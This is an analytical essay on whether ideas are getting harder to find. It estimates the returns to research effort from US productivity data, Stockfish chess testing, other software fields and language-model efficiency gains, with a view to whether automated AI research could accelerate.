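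The four values of r are close, but the standard errors of λ and β are very large. The correlation between TFP and effort is 0.974, and 1 − 0.974² is about 0.05, so the 67 yearly readings contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three readings would if TFP and effort were uncorrelated. This makes the standard errors more than four times as large as they would be without the correlation.

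Erdil and colleagues estimated these errors by bootstrapping, or refitting the model to many artificial datasets that resemble the real one. In 6 of 100 refits, λ was negative, implying that more research slows progress. Excluding those refits gives the stable r of about 0.25 in the last row. If they are included, the standard error of r is 17.4, because r is a ratio that becomes very large when β is near zero.

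They then tested whether effort had any effect. If it had none (λ = 0), evidence of an effect at least this strong would still appear about 13% of the time (p = 0.13). The bootstrap gives about 6%. Both figures are above the usual 5% significance threshold, so the yearly data do not establish that measured research effort influenced American productivity.

### What the failed test undermines

The result is weak evidence that effort had no effect, because a test with about three effective observations would often miss a real effect. The best estimate of λ is above 1, and a conventional 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.9, which includes both zero and the value of 1 that Bloom and colleagues assumed.

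The result also does not support the older hypothesis of constant research productivity, since growth did not rise in proportion to effort. Two explanations remain possible. Either effort matters and difficulty rose steeply, or TFP grew for reasons that the effort series does not capture. In the second case, the data provide no evidence that difficulty rose, and more spending of the kind in the series would not have raised growth.

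The test undermines any claim that the American data alone prove rising difficulty. Erdil and colleagues conclude that r and the finding of a large β are both reliable if one already believes that λ is well above zero, but that a reader who doubts this can defensibly dismiss both. They extend the criticism to the other fields that Bloom and colleagues studied. The criticism applies fully to the estimate for chips, which treats output growth as constant and so cannot test whether effort affects it.

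A poor fit may be partly due to a mismatch between the two series. American productivity also benefits from research abroad, and much American research aims at goals that TFP does not measure. Bloom and colleagues had the same problem in smaller fields. For instance, they gave up on measuring progress in lighting because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, and they could not assemble data on the research behind all of them.

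TFP growth is uncertain because it is the growth left over after economists account for labour and capital. Erdil and colleagues compare two respected estimates for China, which differ mainly in how they measure national income. TFP growth from 1978 to 2004 is 3.6% a year in one and about zero in the other. With the same growth in research effort, the first would give a positive r and the second an r near zero. American figures are much less disputed, but analysts still disagree about how much growth to credit to education or to a better allocation of workers.

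### When research spending follows opportunity

All these methods assume that research effort doesn't depend on a field's prospects or progress. But companies spend more on research when a field looks promising. Progress may then be fast because the opportunities were good, and the fit will attribute it to the additional researchers, making λ too high. Economists call this problem endogeneity. It can also make λ too low if governments or companies increase research because progress has stalled, since high effort will then coincide with slow growth.

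Recessions probably add another bias. They idle factories, which lowers measured TFP, and they reduce profits, which leads companies to cut research. The two series can therefore move together even if research takes a decade to affect output.

The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing research effort. A lottery for research grants would be close to ideal. Erdil and colleagues could not find a convincing instrument with enough data. They doubt that one would have made the US result significant, since instruments typically reduce bias but add noise.

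Evidence of this quality exists for single firms and laboratories, and it is the best reason to believe that λ is above zero. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, cite Howell (2017) and Myers and Lanahan (2022), who used differences in R&D funding unrelated to the firms' own prospects and found that more funding led to more patents. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, describe research on the Diamond Light Source, a large X-ray facility in England. After it opened, scientists nearby published more than scientists elsewhere in the United Kingdom.

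A positive effect on patents or papers does not show how large λ is for the whole economy. A firm's gain from spending more overstates the economy's gain when the firm wins a patent race that its rivals lose, and understates it when other firms learn from the firm's discovery.

Besiroglu and colleagues surveyed existing estimates and settled on values equivalent to a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.5. These imply an r of 0.8, about three times the American figure. Earlier studies often measured new ideas by patents, which may explain part of the gap. Replacing the usual assumption of λ = 1 with a λ of 0.4 would leave the American r at 0.27 but lower β from 3.7 to about 1.5. Difficulty would still rise, but far less steeply.

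### The falling average talent of researchers

Effort may also have grown less than the series suggests. When a profession grows by recruiting less able people, output per researcher falls even if ideas are no harder to find. Guzey and colleagues argued that chip researchers had become less able on average but had no solid data on the change. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates the change in average ability for American researchers as a whole.

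Most of their result comes from the expansion of higher education. The share of American workers with a college degree rose from about 10% in 1960 to 37% in 2017, while the share of those graduates who did research fell from 5.6% to 3.7%. Research therefore grew because there were many more graduates, and Ekerdt and Wu infer that the later graduates were less able on average.

In their model, workers choose whether to attend college and then whether to do research, based on their abilities and the pay on offer. The economists can't observe ability directly, so they infer it from earnings. Pay among graduates became much more unequal after 1960, as it would if colleges had begun to admit people well below the earlier standard. In data that follow the same people over time, researchers who left for other work had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers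 on the margin of the profession are less able than the average researcher.

The model implies that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, or about 1.2% a year. The number of researchers grew by 2.6% a year, so correcting for the fall in ability removes almost half of the growth in research effort. With TFP growing by 1.5% a year and λ set to 1, β falls from 1.72 to 0.93, and r rises from 0.58 to 1.08.

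Even the uncorrected r of 0.58 is twice Erdil and colleagues' estimate. The main reason is that Ekerdt and Wu count researchers from 1960 onwards, and that count grew only half as fast as the spending-based series did from 1948. Subtracting 1.2 percentage points a year from the growth of the spending-based series instead would raise r from 0.27 to about 0.36 and lower β to 2.8. The average ability of researchers would have to have fallen by more than 95% for β to be zero.

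The correction matters for forecasts because the decline in talent ends when the share of workers in research stops rising, whereas difficulty in the Jones law keeps increasing for as long as technology improves. Attributing the whole decline in research productivity to difficulty therefore makes forecasts of long-run growth too low. In the model, with population growing by 1% a year, income per person eventually grows by 1.08% a year with the correction and 0.58% without it.

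The estimated size of the decline depends on the strong assumption that all the growth in pay inequality among graduates came from the changing mix of abilities. If bonuses, global markets or weaker unions also widened pay gaps, talent fell by less than estimated. Ekerdt and Wu respond that their model agrees with an earlier, independent study of college graduates by Carneiro and Lee. The model implies that the pay advantage of a degree would have been 32% higher without the decline in graduates' ability, compared with about 30% in the earlier study.

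Test scores and patents point in the same direction. In a supplement to the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare two groups of young Americans whom government surveys began following in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied scores on a military aptitude test than those in the earlier group, while the scores of other workers hardly changed. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent.

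Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge another possible explanation for the patent evidence. Newer inventors may have more to learn before they can contribute, which economists call the burden of knowledge. Part of the apparent decline in talent, as measured by early-career output, would then reflect the field becoming harder. The aptitude scores avoid this problem because people took the test when they were young.

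A more recent version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data up to 2021, again finds that average ability halved. It concludes that research productivity, adjusted for ability, has declined half as much as earlier work reported.

### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

A different objection is that productivity growth is a poor measure of new ideas, because an invention raises output only after people finance, sell and adopt it. The essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, in the magazine Asterisk, gives the example of better seeds that farmers never buy. Crop yields would stagnate, and the research would look unproductive even though it had succeeded.

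Fort and colleagues study separately how research turns into patents and how patents turn into growth. To do this, they linked American patents to confidential census records for all private employers from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. Asterisk puts the increase at about 50% and reports that breakthrough patents per dollar tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

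Within a given firm, patents also became more responsive to R&D spending. Doubling a firm's R&D went with about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the 2010s, which correspond to λ values of about 0.26 and 0.48. As Fort and colleagues point out, this association is not necessarily causal, but it fits the view that research effort matters.

The test that comes closest to measuring difficulty is whether firms produced fewer patents over time from the same research inputs. Fort and colleagues found a clear long-run decline in only 2 of 18 versions of this test. They also found that firms whose stock of patents grew faster had faster growth in sales per worker, and that this link did not weaken. The part of growth not linked to patents did decline, especially after 2002.

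Patents are an awkward measure, since changes in the law can alter filings without any change in research. A patent may also take less research in information, management and professional services than in manufacturing. Firms in those services reached 66% of breakthrough patents, while manufacturers' share fell from 73% to 12%. Among listed companies, ordinary patents per dollar fell, although quality-adjusted measures rose. The steady link between patents and growth is some evidence that the average patent has not become trivial.

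Patents count absolute progress, which stays steady for a fixed team when β is 1, so a steady number of patents per dollar does not imply that β is zero. If β were zero, patents per unit of effort would rise in proportion to the stock of existing ideas. If the stock quadrupled while patents per unit of effort rose by only 50%, β would be about 0.7.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than the papers' titles suggest. Bloom and colleagues measure percentage gains, while Fort and colleagues count inventions, so the rate of invention can hold steady even as exponential growth becomes more costly.

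The two accounts still differ over why growth has been slow recently. Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets. It cites work by Decker and colleagues, who found that the productivity of individual firms grew as fast as before, but the best firms stopped gaining customers from the rest. Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, which would be a problem with ideas rather than markets. Their firm-level data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

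The answer affects how much adding researchers would help. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that if falling research productivity is the only constraint, many AI researchers would be enough to restore rapid growth. If new products fail to reach the market, more inventions would raise growth much less.

Worse markets could plausibly explain why growth has stayed flat since the late 1970s while real R&D spending roughly tripled. With λ at 0.4, a tripling of effort should have raised growth by only about 55%, so a one-third loss in the conversion of ideas into output would cancel that gain even if β were zero. The longer record is much harder to explain this way. Effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, which at the same λ should have raised growth 3.5-fold, but growth fell by nearly half. If research had not become harder, the economy would have to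 be about six times worse at turning ideas into output than it was in the 1930s.

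## Chess engines and four other kinds of software

We cannot separate λ from β using the American productivity record because research effort and output rose together so smoothly. Erdil and colleagues found more informative data in computer chess. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is open source, so anyone can look up how much each version improved and how much testing its developers were doing at the time. The amount of testing was also much less closely correlated with the program's progress than American research effort was with productivity, which makes it easier to separate the effect of more effort from that of rising difficulty.

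### From chess ratings to computing power

Chess programs, like human players, have Elo ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the points in a long match. Stockfish's developers regularly publish how many Elo points the latest version has gained.

The Jones law needs a measure of output that grows in proportional terms, and Elo points do not. Erdil and colleagues convert them with the developers' own data on how much stronger the program gets when it runs faster:

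efficiency gain = exp(ΔE/143),

where ΔE is the gain in Elo. Under this formula, doubling the available computation is worth 99 points. A version that gains 99 points on the same computer therefore counts as twice as efficient, because it could match its predecessor with half the computation. A gain of 198 points counts as a fourfold improvement.

Research effort is the number of tests completed per day on Fishtest, the shared platform where developers try out changes to the program. The data start in 2013 and include daily testing figures and about 255 efficiency readings, roughly one every two weeks.

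### The fitted exponents

The fit uses maximum likelihood with heavy-tailed noise, which allows for sudden jumps. It gives a β of 0.48 (standard error 0.07), a λ of 0.39 (0.08) and an r of 0.83 (0.15). The standard error of λ is about a fifth of the estimate for chess, compared with more than half for American productivity.

A λ of 0.39 means that doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only about 31%. Progress also gets harder, so after efficiency has doubled, the project needs about 2.3 times as many tests per day to keep up the same percentage growth.

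The estimate of r is a little below 1, the threshold above which fully automated research would accelerate on fixed hardware. The 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 1.12, so r could also be above the threshold. At the central estimate, research would slow gradually. If research effort grew in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency would lower the growth rate by about 6%, and a thousandfold gain would lower it by 44%.

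Whether r is above or below 1 also depends on how Elo points are converted into doublings of efficiency. If doubling the computation were worth 80 points instead of 99, the same Elo gains would amount to 24% more doublings, and r would be 1.02. The formula also simplifies by using one conversion rate for the whole record. If extra computation helps a strong program less than a weak one, the formula undercounts the later gains, which makes β too high and r too low.

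### Why the growth ratio is three times as high

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while testing grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The growth-ratio method did worse here than in any other case Erdil and colleagues examined.

The ratio equals r only in balanced growth. With an r of 0.83 and testing growing by 23% a year, balanced progress would be about 19% a year, far below Stockfish's 55%. In a smoothed version of the record, ten years at average rates of 23% and 55% raise testing tenfold and efficiency about 245-fold. Both figures for progress can be right because, with the fitted exponents, the Jones law produces that rise in efficiency if efficiency growth starts at about 160% a year and slows to about 30%.

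In this smoothed version, much of the progress comes early, when the program is easy to improve. More testing contributes less, because a tenfold increase in testing multiplies the pace of progress by only about 2.5 when λ is 0.39. Dividing the average growth rates ignores the slowdown and attributes all the progress to the growth in testing.

The jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, explains much less of the gap. If the jump was a fourfold gain, removing it from the ten-year total would lower average growth from 55% to 41% a year and the growth ratio from 2.4 to 1.8, which is still more than twice the fitted r.

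The growth-ratio method is still used for AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes to measure the returns to AI research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, which assumes balanced growth. The chess record shows how large the error can be when a field is still far from balanced growth.

### Whether testing affects progress

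The effect of testing on progress is statistically significant in the chess data but not in the American productivity data. If testing had no effect (λ = 0), evidence at least this strong would turn up only about 0.4% of the time (p = 0.004).

Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the testing data help to predict progress. They fitted two models to the first 80% of the record, one with λ free and one with λ fixed at zero, and compared how well each predicted the remaining 20%. The model with λ free gave the later data a probability density about 16 times as high (a difference of 2.79 in natural logarithms). This works out to an advantage of less than 6% per observation over about 51 observations, so the testing data improve the predictions only slightly.

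They chose the 80% cut-off so that the first part would include the 2020 jump. Models fitted only to earlier data have noise close to a bell curve, which makes a jump of that size almost impossible. With an earlier cut-off, the comparison would mostly favor whichever model happened to have slightly heavier tails. Even simulations of the final model rarely produce jumps as large as the one in 2020.

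The test shows an association, which need not be causal. Developers may test more when a new idea looks promising, or when improvements become hard to find, and either would bias the estimate of λ. Erdil and colleagues do not correct for this and warn that a different specification could plausibly overturn the result.

The number of tests is also an incomplete measure of research. It leaves out the thinking behind each change and any work done elsewhere, including the decades of neural network research that made the 2020 jump possible. It is closer to a count of experiments than of researchers, so the fitted r describes what happens when a project runs more experiments, which takes computers as well as ideas. That r may not apply to a project that gains many more researchers but no more computers to test their ideas.

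### Four fields with one observation each

Records as detailed as Stockfish's are rare. For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years, taken from earlier papers on each field:

- Computer vision, where efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to train a system to recognise images at a given level of accuracy.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Here the measure is sample efficiency, or how little experience the program needs to reach a given level of skill.
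- SAT solvers, which determine whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions.
- Linear programming, which finds the best solution to problems such as scheduling or transport when all the constraints are linear.

They measured research effort by counting the different authors who published on each subject, using OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. With a single observation of progress per field, they used Bayesian updating from the wide priors described earlier, which give r a median of 1. The table shows the results, with the growth ratio for comparison.

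| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Period | Total gain | Median r | 90% interval | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 10,000-fold | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 21-fold | 1.6 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 1,400-fold | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 9-fold | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

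All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies wholly above it. The estimated probability that r exceeds 1 is between 75% and 95% for computer vision and reinforcement learning, but only slightly above 50% for linear programming. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same research, describes none of the four results as statistically significant, which is inconsistent with the interval for SAT solvers.

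That interval rests on the weakest output data of the four. The two-year doubling time is inferred from the traditional two-year doubling of Moore's law and a sentence in a 2020 paper by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Progress has been faster than this on some SAT problems and much slower on others. Still, the number of authors grew by only about 8% a year, so the growth ratio would fall to 1 only if efficiency had doubled as slowly as every eight years.

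### How one observation narrows the range

Linear programming shows how a single observation can rule out many values of r. Efficiency rose ninefold in 20 years, and the growth ratio of 1.51 implies that the number of authors rose about 4.3-fold. If λ is 1 and there is no random noise, the Jones law gives the pace at which the field must have started, relative to its balanced pace, as

(9^β − 1)/(4.3 − 1).

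If r is 0.25, then β is 4 and progress must have started about 2,000 times faster than the balanced pace and then slowed enormously. Starting points near the balanced pace are typical under the prior, so this possibility gets little weight. The last column of the table shows the probability of the ninefold gain under each value of r, relative to its probability when r is 1.5.

| r | Starting pace relative to balanced pace | Relative probability of a ninefold gain |
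|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 19% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 9% |

Very low and very high values of r lose most of their probability, but the observation barely distinguishes an r of 1 from an r of 1.5. The answer also depends heavily on the starting pace that the prior treats as typical. If fields typically started at three times their balanced pace, because new fields have many easy improvements, the ninefold gain would be almost as probable with an r of 0.5 as with an r of 1.5, and twice as probable with an r of 1 as with an r of 1.5.

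Chess suggests that such fast starts do occur. In all four fields, the median r lies between the prior's median of 1 and the growth ratio. For Stockfish, the growth ratio was almost three times too high, and an analyst who knew only the start and end of the record would have had to rely mostly on that ratio. If it overstated r by the same factor in the other four fields, only SAT solvers would remain above 1. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor, but one observation per field is not enough to tell whether progress was slowing.

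The single observations constrain the separate exponents even less. The medians for λ range from 1.3 to 2.1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. For SAT solvers, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.39 to 11.3. The interval in every field includes the chess value of 0.39.

### Authors as a measure of research

The growth ratios and doubling times together imply that the number of authors grew by about 64% a year in computer vision, 46% in reinforcement learning, 8% in SAT solving and 7% in linear programming. The computer vision figure amounts to a nearly 600-fold rise in a decade. It is this high because the count includes only papers that OpenAlex classifies under both computer vision and deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), and deep learning was still rare in 2012.

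Many of the new authors had probably worked on computer vision before and switched to deep learning from older techniques. Such a switch raises this count without adding to the number of people trying to make computers recognise images. If a broader count had grown by 20% a year, the growth ratio would be 4.6 instead of 1.45. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to such choices and that they had too little data to compare alternatives.

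A broad count can also mislead. The reinforcement learning figure includes everyone who published on the subject, although many of them were not trying to reduce the amount of experience a program needs. Chan and colleagues point out that leaving out neighbouring fields does not bias the estimate if those fields grow at the same rate as the field itself. Differences in growth rates cause the bias, which can go in either direction.

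Hardware would still affect the estimates even if authors were counted better. Computers improved throughout these periods, which let researchers run larger experiments and try methods that had once been too slow. Epoch AI notes that software and hardware have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, which suggests that each may have helped the other. If faster computers produced some of the gains, the estimates overstate researchers' contribution, and r would be lower on fixed hardware.

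### Which field resembles AI research

Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because it has the best data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) instead treats computer vision as the most relevant of the five, because its methods are closest to those of leading AI systems. Favoring computer vision over chess raises the central estimate from 0.8 to 1.4, across the threshold.

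The threshold of 1 applies exactly when better software lets the same computers run more automated researchers, which depends on how much computation a program needs to run. The chess data measure this kind of efficiency, so they fit better than the computer vision data, even though vision is closer in subject. The vision data measure the computation needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure the experience needed for learning, so an r above 1 in those fields doesn't translate directly into a growing workforce.

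Forethought also makes a rough estimate for algorithms in general. It cites a survey in which the median class of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, American employment in programming rose about 12-fold and the number of computer science degrees rose 20- to 25-fold. Forethought takes this as growth of about 7% a year. Dividing 28% by 7% gives an r of 4, though Forethought warns that the assumptions are questionable.

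The classes in the survey varied widely around the median. Close to half hardly improved at all, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. Because research effort is growing, a class that does not improve has a measured r near zero. Its best algorithm may already be known. Researchers are more likely to compile records for software that has improved a lot, so estimates from the five fields may be higher than the returns to software research in general.

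Forethought uses all these estimates to reach a best guess of 1 to 4 for current AI software. This is higher than the vision estimate alone because it includes improvements that training efficiency leaves out, such as better ways of using a model after training. With hardware held constant, the guess falls to between 0.5 and 2. These adjustments are judgements, and the one for hardware moves the lower end of the range below 1.

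### Re-estimates since 2024

The records for the four smaller fields end between 2018 and 2022. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, re-estimated r for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and added language models. They describe their measure of effort as the number of papers, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. Chan and colleagues, however, describe it as the number of authors.

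Chan and colleagues put the new central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09 is probably for vision, and that of 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. If so, both are somewhat lower than in 2024. Both still include 1, whichever field each belongs to. The typical exponents hardly changed. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, compared with 1.41 and 0.99 for computer vision in the earlier study.

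Correcting for computing power changed the estimates much more than the new data did. Ho and Whitfill consider a case where research depends on both people and experiments, with experiments accounting for about two-thirds of the effect. If automation multiplies the researchers but the supply of computers stays fixed, only the remaining third of the return applies, and all their central estimates of r fall below 1. The two-thirds weight comes from guesses about how a leading AI company divides its research budget, so it may not suit academic work on vision. The correction still suggests that an r above 1 in these fields is weak evidence about research with a fixed stock of computers.

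## Language models: efficiency gains against research inputs

Language models are the software most likely to do automated AI research, so their r matters more than that of chess engines or SAT solvers, but there is much less data on them than on Stockfish. AI companies seldom publish how much computation a model took to train or how much research went into it, so analysts have to infer both output and effort. Their estimates of r range from about 0.4 to more than 3, depending on which figures they choose.

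### Efficiency as a residual

As with computer vision, the output level A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training computation needed for a fixed level of performance. If a 2024 model matches the performance of a 2022 model using a ninth of the training computation, A has risen ninefold in two years, or threefold a year.

Exact matches are rare, because companies mostly use efficiency gains to build better models rather than cheaper ones. Analysts therefore assume that performance depends on "effective compute", A × T, where A is the efficiency of the methods and T is the computation used in training. They estimate how performance rises with T when methods stay the same, and use that relationship to convert better performance into an equivalent increase in computation. If a new model used 5 times as much computation as an older one, but performs as well as the old methods would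 have with 60 times as much, then A has risen by a factor of 12.

Like total factor productivity, this is a residual, so any error in T causes an error of the opposite sign in A. If efficiency rose ninefold in two years, but an analyst overestimates the newer model's training computation by a factor of three, the measured gain is only threefold. Such errors are likely because reliable figures on training computation have been scarce since 2024. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that people tend to overestimate how much computation its models need. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less.

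The residual also combines very different kinds of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated two of them by training small models on every combination of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 operations, better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, while better model designs and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains hardly depended on each other, so they multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

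The large contribution from data makes r harder to estimate. Companies buy some of their data from outside suppliers, but the usual measures of research effort count only staff and chips. If spending on data grew faster than those inputs, research effort grew faster than measured and the true r is lower. Companies also train models on text that other models wrote. An analyst who counts only the computation in the final training run will attribute the gains from the computation used to produce that text to better algorithms.

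### Estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year

The most widely used estimate comes from Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who found in 2024 that the training efficiency of language models had doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues round the central estimate to a tripling each year.

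That estimate covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Companies then improve the model with methods such as reinforcement learning, and these later gains can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

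In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measures the same effect across models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models equally good at predicting text, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% interval 35–75%). About half of the progress therefore came from outside pretraining, though Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models.

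Two estimates try to include the stages after pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues cite Whitfill and colleagues (2025) for an efficiency gain of 3.5 times a year and Ho (2026) for 10 times a year. Over two years, the second rate implies a gain about eight times as large as the first. Errors in estimating computation could explain part of the gap, especially because companies rarely disclose how much computation they use after pretraining. If that amount has grown quickly, an analyst who leaves it out will attribute its effect to algorithmic progress.

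Forethought also considers the compute needed to run a model, which determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. The price of a given level of performance halved about every 3.6 months from November 2021, a roughly tenfold fall each year. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, so Forethought treats this rate as too high. It considers the eight-month doubling time for training efficiency too conservative because that estimate ignores improvements after pretraining. It settles on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency, or fourfold a year.

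Some estimates are lower. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pretraining efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Training time can fall because software uses each chip better, even if the number of operations stays the same.

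| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pretraining | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models, including data | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | Pretraining | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Time to match GPT-2 | Pretraining of a small model | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
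| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3-fold | 8 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | All stages | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| Forethought | Training and running | 4-fold | 6 months |
| Ho (2026) | All stages | 10-fold | 4 months |

### Gains that depend on scale

The difference between small and frontier models matters because the residual method assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, but many don't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example using "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of a network for each piece of text. It might cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 for a training run of 10^20 operations but by a factor of 4 for a run of 10^25.

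Suppose a company adopts this design at the smaller scale, discovers nothing else, and increases its training budget until it reaches the larger scale. Its efficiency relative to the old design rises from 1.1 to 4, a 3.6-fold gain that took no further research. Training computation has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate the increase in scale would take seven or eight years. This one design would therefore add about 18% a year to measured efficiency.

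The residual therefore counts some of the benefit of bigger budgets as algorithmic progress, so r is too high for software progress on a fixed stock of chips. In Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the logarithm of efficiency grew less than half as fast for small models as for frontier models.

Progress on fixed hardware would not necessarily slow to the small-model rate. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips could still look for methods that work well at their current scale. They would lose only the extra gains that existing methods deliver as budgets grow.

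This inflates an estimate less when progress is measured more often. A company that compares each new method with the previous one every three months increases its training budget by less than half between comparisons. It would record the design in the example as a 1.1-fold gain on adoption and would not count the later rise to 4-fold. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress every few months and concludes that scale dependence only slightly weakens the case for accelerating progress. But this reasoning applies to companies' internal records, and published estimates that compare methods many years apart are much more prone to this inflation.

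Patel and Han point out that the bias can also be in the opposite direction. A small model has little room for useless information, so it benefits a lot from carefully filtered data, while a large model may do better with more data of lower average quality. They also argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by preventing failures that don't occur in small ones. An experiment on small models doesn't measure that benefit.

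### Measuring the growth of research effort

Research effort at an AI company has at least three parts: staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI agents that help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues combine them by weighting the growth of each by its share of spending:

g_I = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K,

where L stands for staff, E for experiments and K for agents, and the three shares S add up to 1.

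The weights rest on the assumption that companies get as much research as they can from their budgets. The last dollar spent on staff must then add as much as the last dollar spent on chips, since otherwise a company could get more research by moving money from one to the other. Under this assumption, a 1% increase in an input that takes up 60% of the budget raises total effort by 0.6%. If companies misjudge what their researchers need, the weights will be wrong.

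Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI for 2023–2025, and Whitfill and Wu for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022–2024. These figures count all employees, including those in sales and administration, so research staff may have grown faster or slower.

Computing power has grown slightly faster. The total stock of AI chips has increased about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Computing power for experiments grew at this rate only if its share of the total stayed constant. Companies use most of their research computing for experiments. By one estimate, final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and other analysts found similar proportions at Chinese companies.

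The relative weighting of staff and computing is the least certain part. Cottier and colleagues estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff, weighted at one third, grow 2.5-fold a year and computing, weighted at two thirds, grows 3.3-fold, total effort grows 3.0-fold.

Dividing total R&D spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues did for chips and drugs, would avoid the need for separate series. But wages are a poor deflator when most of the money goes to computing. Suppose a company triples its spending in a year while wages rise by 10% and the price of computing falls by 30%. Dividing by wages alone gives a 2.7-fold rise in effort. Dividing by a price index with a two-thirds weight on computing and one-third on wages gives a 3.7-fold rise. If efficiency also tripled, r would be 1.10 in the first case and 0.84 in the second.

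### Computing power for AI agents

The third input barely existed until recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this to mean that research effort is now growing much faster than before, but they leave the third input out of their main estimate because they don't know how much companies spend on it.

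Agents add less to measured effort than the growth in their computing suggests, because the chips they use would otherwise have run experiments. Suppose that total research computing grows by 80% in six months while the agents' share rises from 0.1% to 10%. Computing for agents grows 180-fold, but computing for experiments grows by only 62%. If the weights on the two are updated as spending shifts, the combined measure still grows by 80%, as it would have without agents. This is because the weights are based on the assumption that a dollar moved from experiments to agents adds no more research than it takes away.

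Effort would grow faster if the agents improved, so that each hour of computing did more research, or if AI tools made human researchers more productive. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR estimated that AI makes them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If AI doubled researchers' productivity within a single year, and staff have a weight of one third, effort would grow 3.8-fold instead of threefold, and an r of 1 would fall to 0.83.

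### The growth ratio for language models

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

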